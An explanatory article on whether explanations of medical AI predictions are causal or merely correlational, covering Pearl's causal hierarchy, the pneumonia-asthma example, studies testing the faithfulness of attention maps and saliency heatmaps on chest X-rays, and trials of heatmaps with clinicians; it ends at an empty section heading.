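# Causal and correlational explanations of medical AI predictions

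## What makes an explanation causal

Medical AI systems use a patient's data, such as a scan, a set of blood tests or a whole health record, to estimate how likely a disease or an outcome is. Most of these systems are too complex for a person to follow from input to output, so developers often add an explanation, such as a coloured overlay on the scan or a list of the patient characteristics that raised the risk score. Researchers use the term "explainable AI" for the methods that produce these explanations.

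Doctors and patients easily read an explanation of a medical AI prediction as a statement about causes. If a system flags a patient for sepsis and low blood pressure is the first reason listed, a doctor may assume the low pressure is part of the course of the illness. That may be true, or low pressure may merely tend to accompany sepsis in the training records. An association is a statistical link between two quantities, whatever produces it. A causal statement describes what would happen to one quantity if someone changed the other.

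### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Much of the vocabulary for this difference comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) sorts questions into three levels by the information needed to answer them.

Association is the lowest level. A typical question is what a doctor can infer about a disease from a symptom. Association is written as P(y | x), the probability of outcome y among the cases in which X is observed to equal x. Ordinary medical prediction models work at this level because training adjusts their outputs to match recorded outcomes as closely as possible.

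The next level is intervention, which covers questions such as whether my headache will go away if I take aspirin. Pearl writes the probability as P(y | do(x)), where the do-operator, do(X = x), means that someone sets X to x from outside rather than just observing it. This probability can differ sharply from P(y | x), which is based on observation alone. People take aspirin because their heads hurt, so aspirin takers in a survey may well report more headaches than other people, even if the drug works. A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning the drug at random.

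Counterfactuals, at the top level, concern what would have happened to the same case had something been different. One example is the question "Did the aspirin stop my headache?" The expression P(y_x | x′, y′) is the probability that Y would have been y had X been x, given that X was in fact x′ and Y was y′. A betting example in *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) shows how counterfactuals differ from interventions. Someone offers you $10,000 for correctly predicting a coin flip, and you guess heads and lose. Guessing heads wins as much on average as guessing tails, so the effect of the intervention is zero. But given that the coin landed tails, guessing tails would have earned you $10,000.

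Answers at a higher level of Pearl's hierarchy also settle the questions at the levels below it. But Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* that, for almost every possible system, data from one level leave some questions at higher levels unanswered. More records or computing power do not help, so an analyst who wants to infer the effect of an action from observed data has to add knowledge of how the system works.

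### Causal graphs, confounders and mediators

A causal graph is the usual way to write that knowledge down. Its arrows run from causes to their direct effects. A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable, giving it as a function of its direct causes and a noise term. Das and Tan (2026), in *From Signals to Causes*, give a small one for disease risk from a chest scan. Risk factors R, such as smoking, cause the disease D; the disease and the scanner settings A together produce the image X; the disease produces the outcome Y:

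D = f(R, noise), X = g(D, A, noise), Y = h(D, noise)

Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a fixed value, which deletes the arrows into it and leaves the other equations unchanged. In this model, a new scanner changes the image but not the outcome, while a cure changes both.

A confounder is a common cause of two variables that makes them associated even if neither affects the other. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) gives a clear example from a New Zealand model of cardiovascular risk built from the records of more than 400,000 people. For a woman who smokes and takes blood-pressure medication, the model predicts a five-year risk of 11%. Changing the entry to "no medication" lowers the predicted risk to 8%, but this does not mean she should stop taking it. The predicted risk probably falls because earlier episodes of high blood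 pressure, which the model omits, led doctors to prescribe the drug and also raised the risk.

If the confounder Z is on record, and no others exist, the analyst can remove its influence with the adjustment formula:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

This means comparing people within each group of Z, then averaging the results over the groups in proportion to their share of the whole population. Pearl points out that in the simplest graph, with only X, Y and Z, we cannot use the data to test whether Z is the only confounder. That assumption has to come from medical knowledge.

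Some papers use "confounder" more loosely. Das and Tan call scanner type a confounder, although in their equations it affects only the image. Scanner type starts to mislead a model when it is associated with disease, for instance when a hospital that owns a particular scanner also treats sicker patients, which makes the hospital the common cause.

A mediator lies on the path from a cause to its effect. Smoking damages the lungs, and damaged lungs make covid-19 more dangerous, so lung disease mediates part of the harm of smoking. In a British analysis of more than 17 million adults, current smokers had a lower estimated hazard of death from covid-19 than non-smokers. Van Geloven and colleagues attribute this to the model's adjustment for lung conditions, which hides the harm that smoking does through them. Some policy-makers took the result to mean that smoking was protective, and France nearly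 left smokers out of its shielding measures. Adjusting for a third variable can therefore remove confounding or introduce a new error, depending on the direction of the causal relationships.

### The pneumonia and asthma case

The best-known example in medical AI comes from a mid-1990s American project described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). The project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One of its systems learned readable rules, including one that said pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying. The doctors on the project thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals rushed asthma patients to intensive care, and the care worked so well that their mortality fell below average.

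Invented numbers show the mechanism. Assume that, apart from asthma, chance alone decides who goes to intensive care.

| | Share in intensive care | Deaths in intensive care | Deaths elsewhere | Deaths overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 90% | 5% | 20% | 6.5% |
| No asthma | 10% | 2.5% | 10% | 9.25% |

The last column is calculated from the others, as 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5% for patients with asthma and 0.1 × 2.5% + 0.9 × 10% = 9.25% for patients without it. Asthma doubles the risk of death at either level of care, but asthma patients die less often overall because most of them get the treatment that cuts mortality to a quarter.

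A model that gives asthma patients a 6.5% risk of death is correct as a forecast. Van Geloven and colleagues call this a risk "under current care", and it holds as long as hospitals treat these patients the same way. The project's aim, however, was to use the forecast to change that treatment. Suppose a hospital sends home everyone with a predicted risk below 8%. All the asthma patients would go home, where their risk is 20%, and 200 of every thousand would die instead of 65. To make the triage decision, the hospital needs P(death | asthma, do(home care)), which the model did not estimate.

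Care is a mediator in this story, though writers often describe it as a confounder. Asthma leads to intensive care, which prevents death. In the invented hospital, asthma and death have no common cause, and asthma really does lower mortality through the doctors' response to it. The error is to treat a mortality figure that includes that response as the risk patients would face without it.

If the hospital asks instead how intensive care affects mortality, asthma becomes a confounder, since it affects both the care and the outcome. If one patient in ten has asthma, the raw death rates are 3.75% in intensive care and about 10.1% elsewhere. The adjustment formula gives 2.75% and 11%. The raw comparison understates the benefit because half of the patients in intensive care have asthma.

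Even these complete tables are not enough to answer counterfactual questions, such as whether an asthma patient who survived intensive care would have died elsewhere. If everyone who dies in intensive care would also have died elsewhere, the probability is 15 in 95, about 16%. If none of them would have, it is 20 in 95, about 21%. A perfect trial could not narrow this range, because no patient receives both kinds of care. Wang and colleagues make the general point that such answers depend on how a person's two possible outcomes are related, which cannot be learned from data.

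The table simplifies the historical record. The intensive care explanation was the doctors' judgement, and nobody randomised patients to test it. A conference abstract about the same project, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds another explanation, that people with asthma probably notice breathing trouble sooner and reach a doctor faster. Some published papers still present associations as causes. *Significant association between asthma and a lower risk of mortality*, a meta-analysis of covid-19 patients in Spain, reports an odds ratio of 0.78 and concludes that asthma "reduced the risk of death by 22%".

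The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a weighted sum of features. (AUC measures how well a model ranks patients; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.) The team rejected the networks because, although it could have repaired the asthma error, it could not see what similar errors the networks contained. Logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but a person could find the weight and change it.

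Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a more flexible but still readable model to 14,199 pneumonia patients from the project. It reproduced the asthma pattern and showed equally suspicious reductions in risk for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. They proposed deleting such terms or redrawing them by hand. Deleting the asthma term removes the false reassurance but does not reveal the patient's risk at home. In the invented hospital, a model without that term would give an asthma patient a risk of about 9%, less than half her risk at home.

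### The model and the patient as two systems

The asthma rule accurately described what a model had learned. The doctors supplied the medical cause, using their knowledge of a different system, the hospital care that asthma patients receive.

A trained model is a causal system because its inputs cause its output. An investigator can set any input to any value, hold the others fixed, and rerun the model as often as needed without harming anyone. The investigator can also test counterfactuals, because the same computation can run twice on the same case. For example, changing asthma from "yes" to "no" in a patient's record raises the predicted risk from 6.5% to 9.25%. This shows how the recorded value affects the model's prediction, not how asthma affects the patient.

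Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, represent the distinction in a causal graph. They draw each feature twice, once as a property of the real object and once as the input the algorithm receives. In normal use the two have the same value. An experiment on the model cuts the link between them and changes only the input, so measuring the input's effect on the output neither requires nor provides knowledge of causes in the outside world. Janzing and colleagues drew the distinction to settle how to compute Shapley values, a common way to divide a prediction among its features.

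*Causality in Explainable AI*, a post by CHAI, a British research hub for causality in healthcare AI, describes a model that classified brain scans for a type of tumour. An explanation tool searched each scan for a region sufficient to produce the model's answer. On one scan, the region coincided with the tumour. On another, the answer was again correct, but the region was the patient's eyeball, which caused the classification but not the tumour.

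Every explanation of a medical prediction involves two causal questions: what in the input caused the model's output, and what causes the patient's disease or would change its course. Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what drives the output, so it concerns only the first question. A perfectly faithful explanation can identify a feature that has no causal role in the disease. Drawing a causal conclusion about the patient requires evidence from outside the model, such as a trial, an observational study with a defensible causal graph, or settled physiology.

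### Describe, predict or explain

In 2010, Galit Shmueli set out a related distinction in statistics between description, prediction and explanation. Carriero, de Hond and colleagues apply it to medicine in *Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025). Description summarises patterns in data, such as which characteristics are more common among women with breast cancer. Prediction aims to estimate risks accurately for new patients. Explanation aims to identify causes, for example to establish how a patient's risk would change if he stopped smoking. On Carriero and colleagues' account, explainable AI provides description. When a model has learned associations, even a tool that displays them clearly shows only associations.

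They support this with a simulation in which they know the truth because they wrote it. Smoking causes hypertension, which causes kidney disease. Diabetes causes kidney disease and also leads doctors to prescribe insulin. Age raises the risk of kidney disease, and both age and kidney disease put people in hospital. Carriero and colleagues trained a model on 20,000 simulated hospital patients, with smoking, hypertension, age and insulin as inputs, and then ranked the features with SHAP, the common software for Shapley values. The model predicted well, with an AUC of 0.80 on 100,000 new cases. The ranking matched the causes badly:

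- Insulin came first, although it has no effect on kidney disease. It stood in for diabetes, the confounder that the model lacked.
- Smoking came last, because hypertension, the mediator, already carried its information.
- Greater age appeared to lower the risk. The data held only hospital patients, and a young person in hospital is more likely to be there because of kidney disease. Hospital admission is a collider, a common effect of two variables, and selecting on a collider can create or reverse an association.

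The example shows that a good model can come with a causally misleading explanation. Because the example was constructed, it is not evidence of how often this happens in practice. A more transparent model would not have helped, since the coefficients of a simple regression have the same problem. The assumptions needed to interpret them causally usually hold for one variable at most. The odd result for age is correct among hospital patients and may improve predictions for them, so it is not a fault in the model.

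### "Causality in disguise"

Karimi (2026) makes a broader claim in *Position: Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*. He notes that the field has hundreds of methods but no agreed standard for a correct explanation, and argues that the causal model of the system being asked about is that standard. He reduces the field to six questions and assigns them to Pearl's levels. The questions of association are what explains the distribution of the data and what factors generate it. The questions of intervention are how a model turns inputs into outputs and how its internal parts work. The counterfactual questions are why the model made a particular decision and why that decision would have differed for another input.

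Two theorems support the thesis. Anyone who has the true structural causal model can answer all six questions, and anyone with a different model gets at least one wrong. The second theorem supports the thesis less than it seems to, because it follows almost immediately from how Karimi sets up the problem. He defines a correct answer as the one the true model gives, and he assumes that any two different models disagree on at least one of the six questions. He compares the result to the theoretical optimum in prediction, which nobody attains but methods can still approximate.

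Karimi concedes that this replaces a hard problem with an equally hard one. Learning a causal graph from data requires large samples and strong assumptions, and often leaves several possible graphs. The difficulty differs greatly between the two systems. A neural network's complete causal model is available because it is the program itself, but it is hard to condense billions of operations into something a person can understand. The patient's causal graph is mostly unknown, and Carriero and colleagues note that clinical prediction models with many variables rarely have one. How much causal knowledge an explanation needs also depends on who is asking, and Karimi accepts that associations may be enough for someone who only wants to detect patterns, biases or anomalies.

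### What developers, clinicians and patients ask

Developers mostly ask about the model, for example whether it relies on the tumour or the eyeball, and whether it will fail when the scanner changes. Experiments on the model can show directly what it relies on, and can reveal signs that it may fail on a different scanner. An explanation can also suggest a medical hypothesis, which then needs its own test.

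Clinicians want to know how far to trust a particular output, partly because they remain legally responsible for a wrong decision. Whether explanations help them is in dispute. Critics argue that medicine relies on many treatments whose mechanism nobody fully understands, and that current explanation tools are unreliable. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) revisits such criticisms and defends the need for explainable AI. A common use of explanations is to check whether the listed reasons make medical sense. That check has limits, because a doctor might reject a sound model, such as the simulated kidney model, over its result for age. When clinicians have to decide whom to admit or treat, they need to know what would happen to the patient under each option.

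Patients ask why they are at risk and what they can do about it. Both questions are about the body, and neither can be answered with a list of influential features. In the kidney simulation, a woman with diabetes who reads that insulin raised her risk score could lower the score by stopping insulin, but this would damage her health.

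## Attention maps and saliency heatmaps

A saliency heatmap is an image overlay that marks the regions said to matter for a prediction. If a model reports an enlarged heart on a chest X-ray, for example, the overlay may colour the heart red. At best, the colours show which parts of the image caused the model's output, not why the patient's heart is enlarged.

Developers still need to check whether the areas highlighted in a heatmap affected the model's prediction, because the most common methods of computing heatmaps don't involve removing part of the scan to see whether the prediction changes.

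### How the main methods work

Many recent medical models are transformers. A transformer cuts the image into patches and turns each patch, and each piece of text, into a list of numbers known as a token. In every layer, each token takes in information from the others, in proportions known as attention weights:

α_ij = softmax_j(q_i · k_j / √d), output_i = Σ_j α_ij v_j

Here q_i and k_j are vectors that the model computes from tokens i and j, and d is the number of entries in each. The softmax function rescales the results so that the weights for each token i sum to 1. The vector v_j, called the value, is the information that token j contributes.

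An attention map shows the attention weights α as an image. In a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text, the map usually shows how much weight the last piece of text gives to each image patch. Each layer computes several sets of weights in parallel, and a model may have dozens of layers, so whoever draws the map must choose which sets to average.

After the first layer, a patch's token already contains information from other patches. Samira Abnar and Willem Zuidema introduced attention rollout in 2020 to take account of this mixing. Rollout averages the weights in each layer l into one matrix A_l. It then adds the identity matrix I, because each layer also passes every token along unchanged, and multiplies the layers together:

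R = Â_L Â_(L−1) … Â_1, where Â_l = ½(A_l + I)

The result estimates how much of each original patch reaches the final token. It leaves out the values v and all the other calculations in the network.

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues published in 2017, was designed for convolutional networks. These networks slide small filters over the image, and each filter k produces a grid of activations A^k. For a diagnosis c with score y_c, Grad-CAM computes:

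w_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂y_c/∂A^k_ij, heatmap = ReLU(Σ_k w_k A^k)

The derivative measures how fast the score would rise if one activation rose slightly, and w_k averages it over all Z positions in the grid. ReLU sets negative values to zero, so the heatmap keeps only evidence in favour of the diagnosis. In DenseNet121, a common network for chest X-rays, the last grid has only 7 × 7 cells for a 224 × 224 pixel image, and enlarging it produces the smooth blobs on the screen.

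A gradient can also miss an important feature when the output has levelled off. Suppose a score F rises with a pixel's brightness x until x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although brightness is the only reason for the score. Integrated gradients, a 2017 method by Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, adds up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline x′, often a black image, to the actual image:

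IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂x_i dt

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the pixel gets 2 × 0.5 = 1, the full score. The scores of all pixels add up to F(x) − F(x′), but impossibility theorems show that this property does not make them a reliable guide to how the model would respond to a change. A pixel as dark as the baseline scores zero however the model uses it. Air looks dark on an X-ray, so a black baseline understates the importance of the pocket of air that reveals a collapsed lung.

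To find out whether a region of a scan caused the model's answer, an investigator has to change that region and see whether the answer changes. Attention weights and rollout only describe part of the computation, and Grad-CAM only describes how the output responds to a very small change. Integrated gradients runs the model on altered images, but with a black baseline these are dimmed copies of the entire scan, so they don't isolate any one region.

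### Why a large weight need not mean a large effect

An attention map shows the weight on each image patch but not the value that the weight multiplies. Suppose a model is deciding whether a heart is enlarged. A patch over the heart has a weight of 0.8, but its value would push the answer towards "yes" by only 0.1 at full weight. A patch near the collarbone has a weight of 0.2, and its value would push the answer by 3. The heart patch contributes 0.08 and the collarbone patch 0.6, so the answer depends mostly on the collarbone patch even though the map highlights the heart.

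When evidence is redundant, a region can also have a large attention weight but little effect on the prediction. If fluid is visible in both lungs, hiding either lung may leave the answer unchanged, even if both have large weights and large values. Because tokens mix, a large weight on one patch in a middle layer may pass on evidence that came from elsewhere in the image.

In 2019, language model researchers argued over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace studied text classifiers, including some that read hospital notes for signs of diabetes and anaemia. A word's attention weight often correlated only weakly with how much the prediction changed when the word was left out. For many texts, Jain and Wallace could also find very different weights that gave almost the same prediction. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval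 Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that finding alternative weights for each text separately does not show that a trained model would ever produce them. They trained complete models to reach similar predictions with different weights, but the original weights worked better when transferred to a simpler model. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention can still be one plausible explanation among several.

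Early tests on chest X-rays mostly measured how accurately heatmaps located disease. In 2022, Saporta and colleagues compared seven heatmap methods with outlines drawn by radiologists. Grad-CAM did best overall, but all seven located disease less accurately than a radiologist, and the gap was largest for small or irregularly shaped findings.

### Hiding patches to test the map

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, tested the heatmaps of medical vision-language models by intervention. They divided each chest X-ray into a 16 × 16 grid, replaced one of the 256 patches at a time with grey, and reran the model. The effect of a patch is the drop in the model's margin, which is how strongly it favours its answer:

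δ = m_original − m_occluded

The 256 effects form an occlusion map. Sadanandan and Behzadan compared it with the attention map using Spearman correlation, which is 1 if both rank the patches in the same order, 0 if the rankings are unrelated and −1 if the rankings are reversed.

They mainly tested MedGemma-4B, an open medical model from Google, in its base form and in two fine-tuned versions, one with changes to layers 15 to 19 and one with changes to all 34 layers. They also tested Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose model, and LLaVA-RAD, a radiology model. They tested only the answers of CheXagent, a chest X-ray model, because it does not expose its attention to the image. The questions came from PadChest, a public X-ray collection in which radiologists had drawn boxes around the findings in 637 of the cases.

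| Model | Correlation of attention with occlusion effect | Share of occlusion effect inside the box | Share of attention inside the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, base | −0.098 | 14.8% | 8.7% |
| MedGemma, layers 15–19 tuned | −0.050 | 14.7% | 8.5% |
| MedGemma, all layers tuned | −0.168 | 18.0% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3-VL | −0.117 | 3.1% | 19.8% |
| LLaVA-RAD | +0.137 | 0.5% | 6.6% |

In the MedGemma models and Qwen3-VL, image patches that received more attention tended to have slightly less effect on the answer. Retraining the two tuned versions on 12,000 examples instead of 500 left the correlations negative, at −0.115 and −0.145. Rollout, integrated gradients and attention multiplied by its gradient are more elaborate methods, but they did no better. Their correlations for the MedGemma models were all between −0.18 and −0.28 when Sadanandan and Behzadan used the size of each effect and ignored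 its direction.

The last two columns show a difference between the models that the correlations do not. The MedGemma models depend on the diseased area more than their attention maps suggest, while Qwen3-VL depends on it less. A fifth of Qwen3-VL's attention falls inside the radiologist's box, but hiding patches there accounts for only about 3% of the total effect.

LLaVA-RAD has the only positive correlation, but it is misleading. The model gives the same answer without the image in 99.1% of cases, so a heatmap has very little effect to explain. Spearman correlation compares ranks and ignores size, so tiny effects can produce the same value as large ones. Sadanandan and Behzadan also cite the 0.5% share inside the box as a sign that LLaVA-RAD barely uses the image. This is weaker evidence, since a low share could also mean that the effects lie elsewhere in the image.

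### Which results carry the conclusion

Sadanandan and Behzadan conclude that the heatmaps are "reassuring but not faithful". They argue that the heatmaps are at fault, not the tests, because two conventional image classifiers trained on chest X-rays, a DenseNet121 and a ResNet50, pass the same tests with Grad-CAM. Their results only partly support this argument.

One test measured how well heatmaps overlapped with radiologists' pixel outlines on 643 samples from another collection, CheXlocalize. The fraction of the heatmap inside the outline was 0.209 for a classifier control and 0.214 for raw attention in the fully tuned MedGemma. The hottest point of the heatmap fell inside the outline in 37.5% of cases for the classifier and 42.9% for MedGemma.

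Comparison with shuffled heatmaps also cannot show that classifier heatmaps work and vision-language heatmaps fail. The classifier's hit rate was 12.5 percentage points above the shuffled rate, while the rate for gradient-weighted attention in the other tuned MedGemma was 17.1 points above it. The classifiers' results are statistically clear, but so are many of the results for the tuned MedGemma models.

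The result on PadChest is less favourable to attention. The base MedGemma's most attended patches covered less of the true boxes (3.7%) than of shifted boxes (4.2%), boxes of random size (4.8%) or boxes placed far away (5.2%). But this is also a test of location, and a model may rely on something outside the box.

Only the occlusion test bears directly on cause. Sadanandan and Behzadan do not report occlusion correlations for the classifiers, although they state in a caption that the classifiers pass all three parts of the protocol. The nearest substitute is an insertion test, which restores the image piece by piece, starting with the regions the heatmap ranks highest, and measures how quickly the model's score recovers. DenseNet scored 0.690, compared with 0.666 when the regions were restored in random order. The difference of 0.024 is statistically clear but small, and the largest difference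 among the vision-language models was the same size.

The case against attention maps therefore depends on the occlusion correlations within the vision-language models. These correlations show that a reader cannot use the maps to find the patches that matter, but they do not establish that attention reliably ranks patches in reverse order of importance. With a correlation of −0.168, the two rankings share less than 3% of their variation, and on a further set of 300 questions from the VinDr-CXR collection, the MedGemma correlations were slightly positive, between 0.053 and 0.061.

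If a classifier had passed the occlusion test, that would also have ruled out a defect in the test itself. Hiding one small patch at a time can miss evidence that is spread over many patches or repeated in both lungs. The grey fill also makes the image unnatural, though Sadanandan and Behzadan found no fill that made the correlation positive.

### A radiologist's box is not the model's evidence

Tests of location assume that the model should rely on the same part of the image as a radiologist, and they do not measure whether a heatmap is faithful to the model. A model may have learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no medical bearing on it. For example, hospitals often use portable X-ray machines for patients too ill to leave their beds, so the marker these machines leave on the image can predict serious disease. If a model relies on the marker,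 a faithful heatmap highlights it and scores zero for overlap with the radiologist's box. A heatmap that highlights the diseased lung instead scores high but hides the model's reliance on the marker.

Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, tried to close this gap. They built a benchmark, MedGround-Bench, from cases in which they could show that the model depended on the box. They began with three collections of annotated chest X-rays and asked of each finding whether there was evidence of it in the image. A case stayed in the benchmark only if it passed three filters:

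1. The model answers correctly on the original X-ray.
2. An image editor called RadEdit removes the finding from inside the box, and the model changes its answer.
3. RadEdit alters the image outside the box, and the model keeps its answer.

Xiong and colleagues applied the filters to six open models: two versions each of Qwen2.5-VL, Gemma 3 and MedGemma. This left 3,940 samples, 1,880 with a direct yes-or-no answer and 2,060 with step-by-step reasoning before the answer. They then ran 11 explanation methods and measured the overlap between the highlighted region and the box by dividing the area the two share by the total area they cover together. The table gives the average overlap in per cent for direct answers.

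| Method | ImaGenome | VinDr-CXR | PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 15.9 | 6.9 | 14.3 |
| Attention rollout | 2.7 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 5.7 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.2 | 7.7 | 22.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.5 | 8.5 | 20.3 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 30.5 | 7.4 | 18.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 11.7 | 9.4 | 13.1 |
| Asking the model for the location | 8.2 | 2.5 | 7.6 |
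| Asking, then outlining with MedSAM | 37.6 | 8.3 | 21.8 |
| Occlusion | 22.2 | 13.6 | 20.6 |
| Random masking (RISE) | 19.2 | 10.1 | 16.8 |

None of the 11 methods did well on all three collections. Gradient-weighted attention scored highest of them on two, but did so by highlighting very large areas. Its regions contained nearly the whole box every time, and on VinDr-CXR less than 8% of the highlighted area lay inside the box. Xiong and colleagues' own method, MedFocus, which blanks out whole anatomical regions, had a higher overlap than all 11 on every collection.

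The scoring method explains part of the heatmaps' poor results. To compare a heatmap with a box, a researcher has to choose how high a pixel's value must be to count as highlighted. Xiong and colleagues first used one fixed threshold. When they tuned it for each model and method on separate cases, the average overlap rose from 14.0% to 25.3% for raw attention and from 13.2% to 26.4% for integrated gradients. The overlap for occlusion rose less, from 20.4% to 25.8%, so it lost its lead.

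The filters show that the model needed something inside the box, but it may have used only a small part of the box. A model could recognise an enlarged heart from one edge of its outline, and a heatmap that marked just that edge would be faithful but get a low overlap score. The occlusion results fit this possibility. Of the 11 methods, occlusion had the largest share of its highlighted area inside the box on all three collections, yet it covered only 37% to 44% of the box. Its low overlap scores are also a reason for caution about *Attention Without Grounding*, which uses a similar procedure as its ground truth.

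Few cases pass MedGround-Bench's filters. Only 2.3% of samples were both correct and dependent on the box in the way the filters require for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and 4.9% were for Lingshu-7B, a medical model built on it. The benchmark therefore tests heatmaps on unusually clean cases. Doctors would most want a warning when a model gives the right answer for the wrong reason, but the benchmark excludes those cases because nobody knows where the correct heatmap should point.

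### Bright and sharp features attract the heat

Researchers can avoid that problem by creating the shortcut themselves. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs and added a translucent watermark to some of the photographs. In one training set, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark, so it helped to predict the label. In another, half of the dogs and half of the cats had it, so it did not help. A third set had no watermarks.

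The networks trained on the first set learned the shortcut. Their AUC was 0.92 on similar photographs and fell to 0.79 when the watermark no longer indicated the animal. Networks trained on the balanced set had an AUC of about 0.89 in both tests. A useful heatmap should therefore highlight the watermark much more strongly for the first networks than for the second.

Clark and colleagues found almost no such difference when they tested integrated gradients and four other methods. With each method, the watermarked area received about twice the average importance in all three groups. The presence of a watermark in a test photograph explained 45% to 67% of the variation in that area's importance, while whether the network had learned from informative or balanced watermarks explained only 2% to 3%. A simple edge-detection filter, which uses no information from the network, produced similar pictures.

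Brightness also strongly affected the importance scores. Clark and colleagues reversed the colour code, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels, and retrained the networks. The photographs looked the same and the networks performed equally well, but two of the methods now gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without the watermark. For integrated gradients, this happened in two of the three training conditions.

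Heatmaps gave the watermark the most importance in the networks trained without watermarks, which may not be the error it appears to be. The AUC of these networks fell from 0.90 on clean photographs to 0.87 when half the photographs of each animal had watermarks, so the unfamiliar mark was probably changing their outputs. A heatmap that highlights the mark could therefore be faithful, even though the mark is unrelated to which animal is shown. Comparing networks trained with informative and balanced watermarks avoids this ambiguity, because both groups were trained on watermarked photographs and only one depended on the mark to identify the animal.

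The experiment used everyday photographs and did not include Grad-CAM or attention maps, but it still undermines a common argument in medical imaging, that if a heatmap highlights a scanner mark, the model must rely on that mark. The heatmap may highlight the mark only because it is bright and has sharp edges. A developer can test whether the model relies on the mark by removing it and seeing whether the prediction changes.

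### What heatmaps do for clinicians

An unfaithful heatmap might still help a doctor by drawing attention to something easy to overlook, and a doctor might ignore a faithful one. Trials with clinicians directly test whether heatmaps help doctors.

In the best-known trial, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), clinicians in 13 American states judged whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, 231 of them saw AI predictions alone, and 226 saw predictions with explanations in the form of heatmaps on the patients' chest X-rays.

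Jabbour and colleagues found that predictions from a sound model raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points over their unaided baseline. Adding heatmaps brought the gain to 4.4 points, so the heatmaps contributed little. Predictions from deliberately biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without heatmaps and 9.1 points with them, a difference that chance could explain.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes heatmaps that exposed a model's bias by highlighting irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians therefore had the information they needed to distrust the model, but seeing the heatmaps did not prevent most of the harm to their diagnostic accuracy.

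The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons that also measured the effect of the heatmap separately from that of the prediction. The surgeons read 25 brain MRI scans and were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a gradient heatmap. The improvement from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

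*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) found that 76 dermatologists were 2.8 percentage points more accurate with explained predictions than with predictions alone. Unlike a heatmap alone, the system named the features that dermatologists look for and showed where they were on the mole.

Xu, Hu and colleagues tested plain Grad-CAM on a larger scale in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026). They asked 623 lay people to tell melanoma from harmless moles. Accuracy rose by 4.8 percentage points with a prediction alone and by 5.5 with a Grad-CAM heatmap. It rose by 8.6 and 9.5 points respectively when the AI was right, and fell by 14.6 and 15.3 when it was wrong. The heatmap barely changed how people used the advice and did not help them spot errors.

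Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task, naming the skin disease in a photograph. The physicians gained most from the prediction alone, and Grad-CAM made them more confident. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians performed best without an explanation, but the differences in accuracy between types of explanation were not statistically significant. Wrong advice did the physicians little harm, but this may be weaker evidence of resilience than it seems. They had little accuracy to lose, because their diagnoses before seeing any advice were right only 11.5% of the time.

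The most favourable recent result comes from a trial on bleeding in the brain, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in October 2026. Fifty radiologists and 75 less experienced clinicians each read 50 head CT scans under three conditions: without AI, with an AI prediction, and with a prediction plus annotations on the scan. The AI was right in 80% of cases. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) reports that correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84 compared with no AI. This would raise the accuracy of a reader who is normally right 80% of the time to 88%. Reading time did not fall significantly.

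That figure combines the effect of the prediction with the effect of the annotations, and it leaves out the cases in which the AI was wrong. *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report of what appears to be the same trial, supports the annotations more directly. Clinicians lost more accuracy by rejecting correct advice than by accepting wrong advice, and annotations made them less likely to reject correct advice, especially on difficult scans with a bleed. An annotation can do this even if it does not faithfully show what the model relied on, because a doctor who missed a bleed can confirm it on the scan once it is marked.

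## Rankings of feature importance

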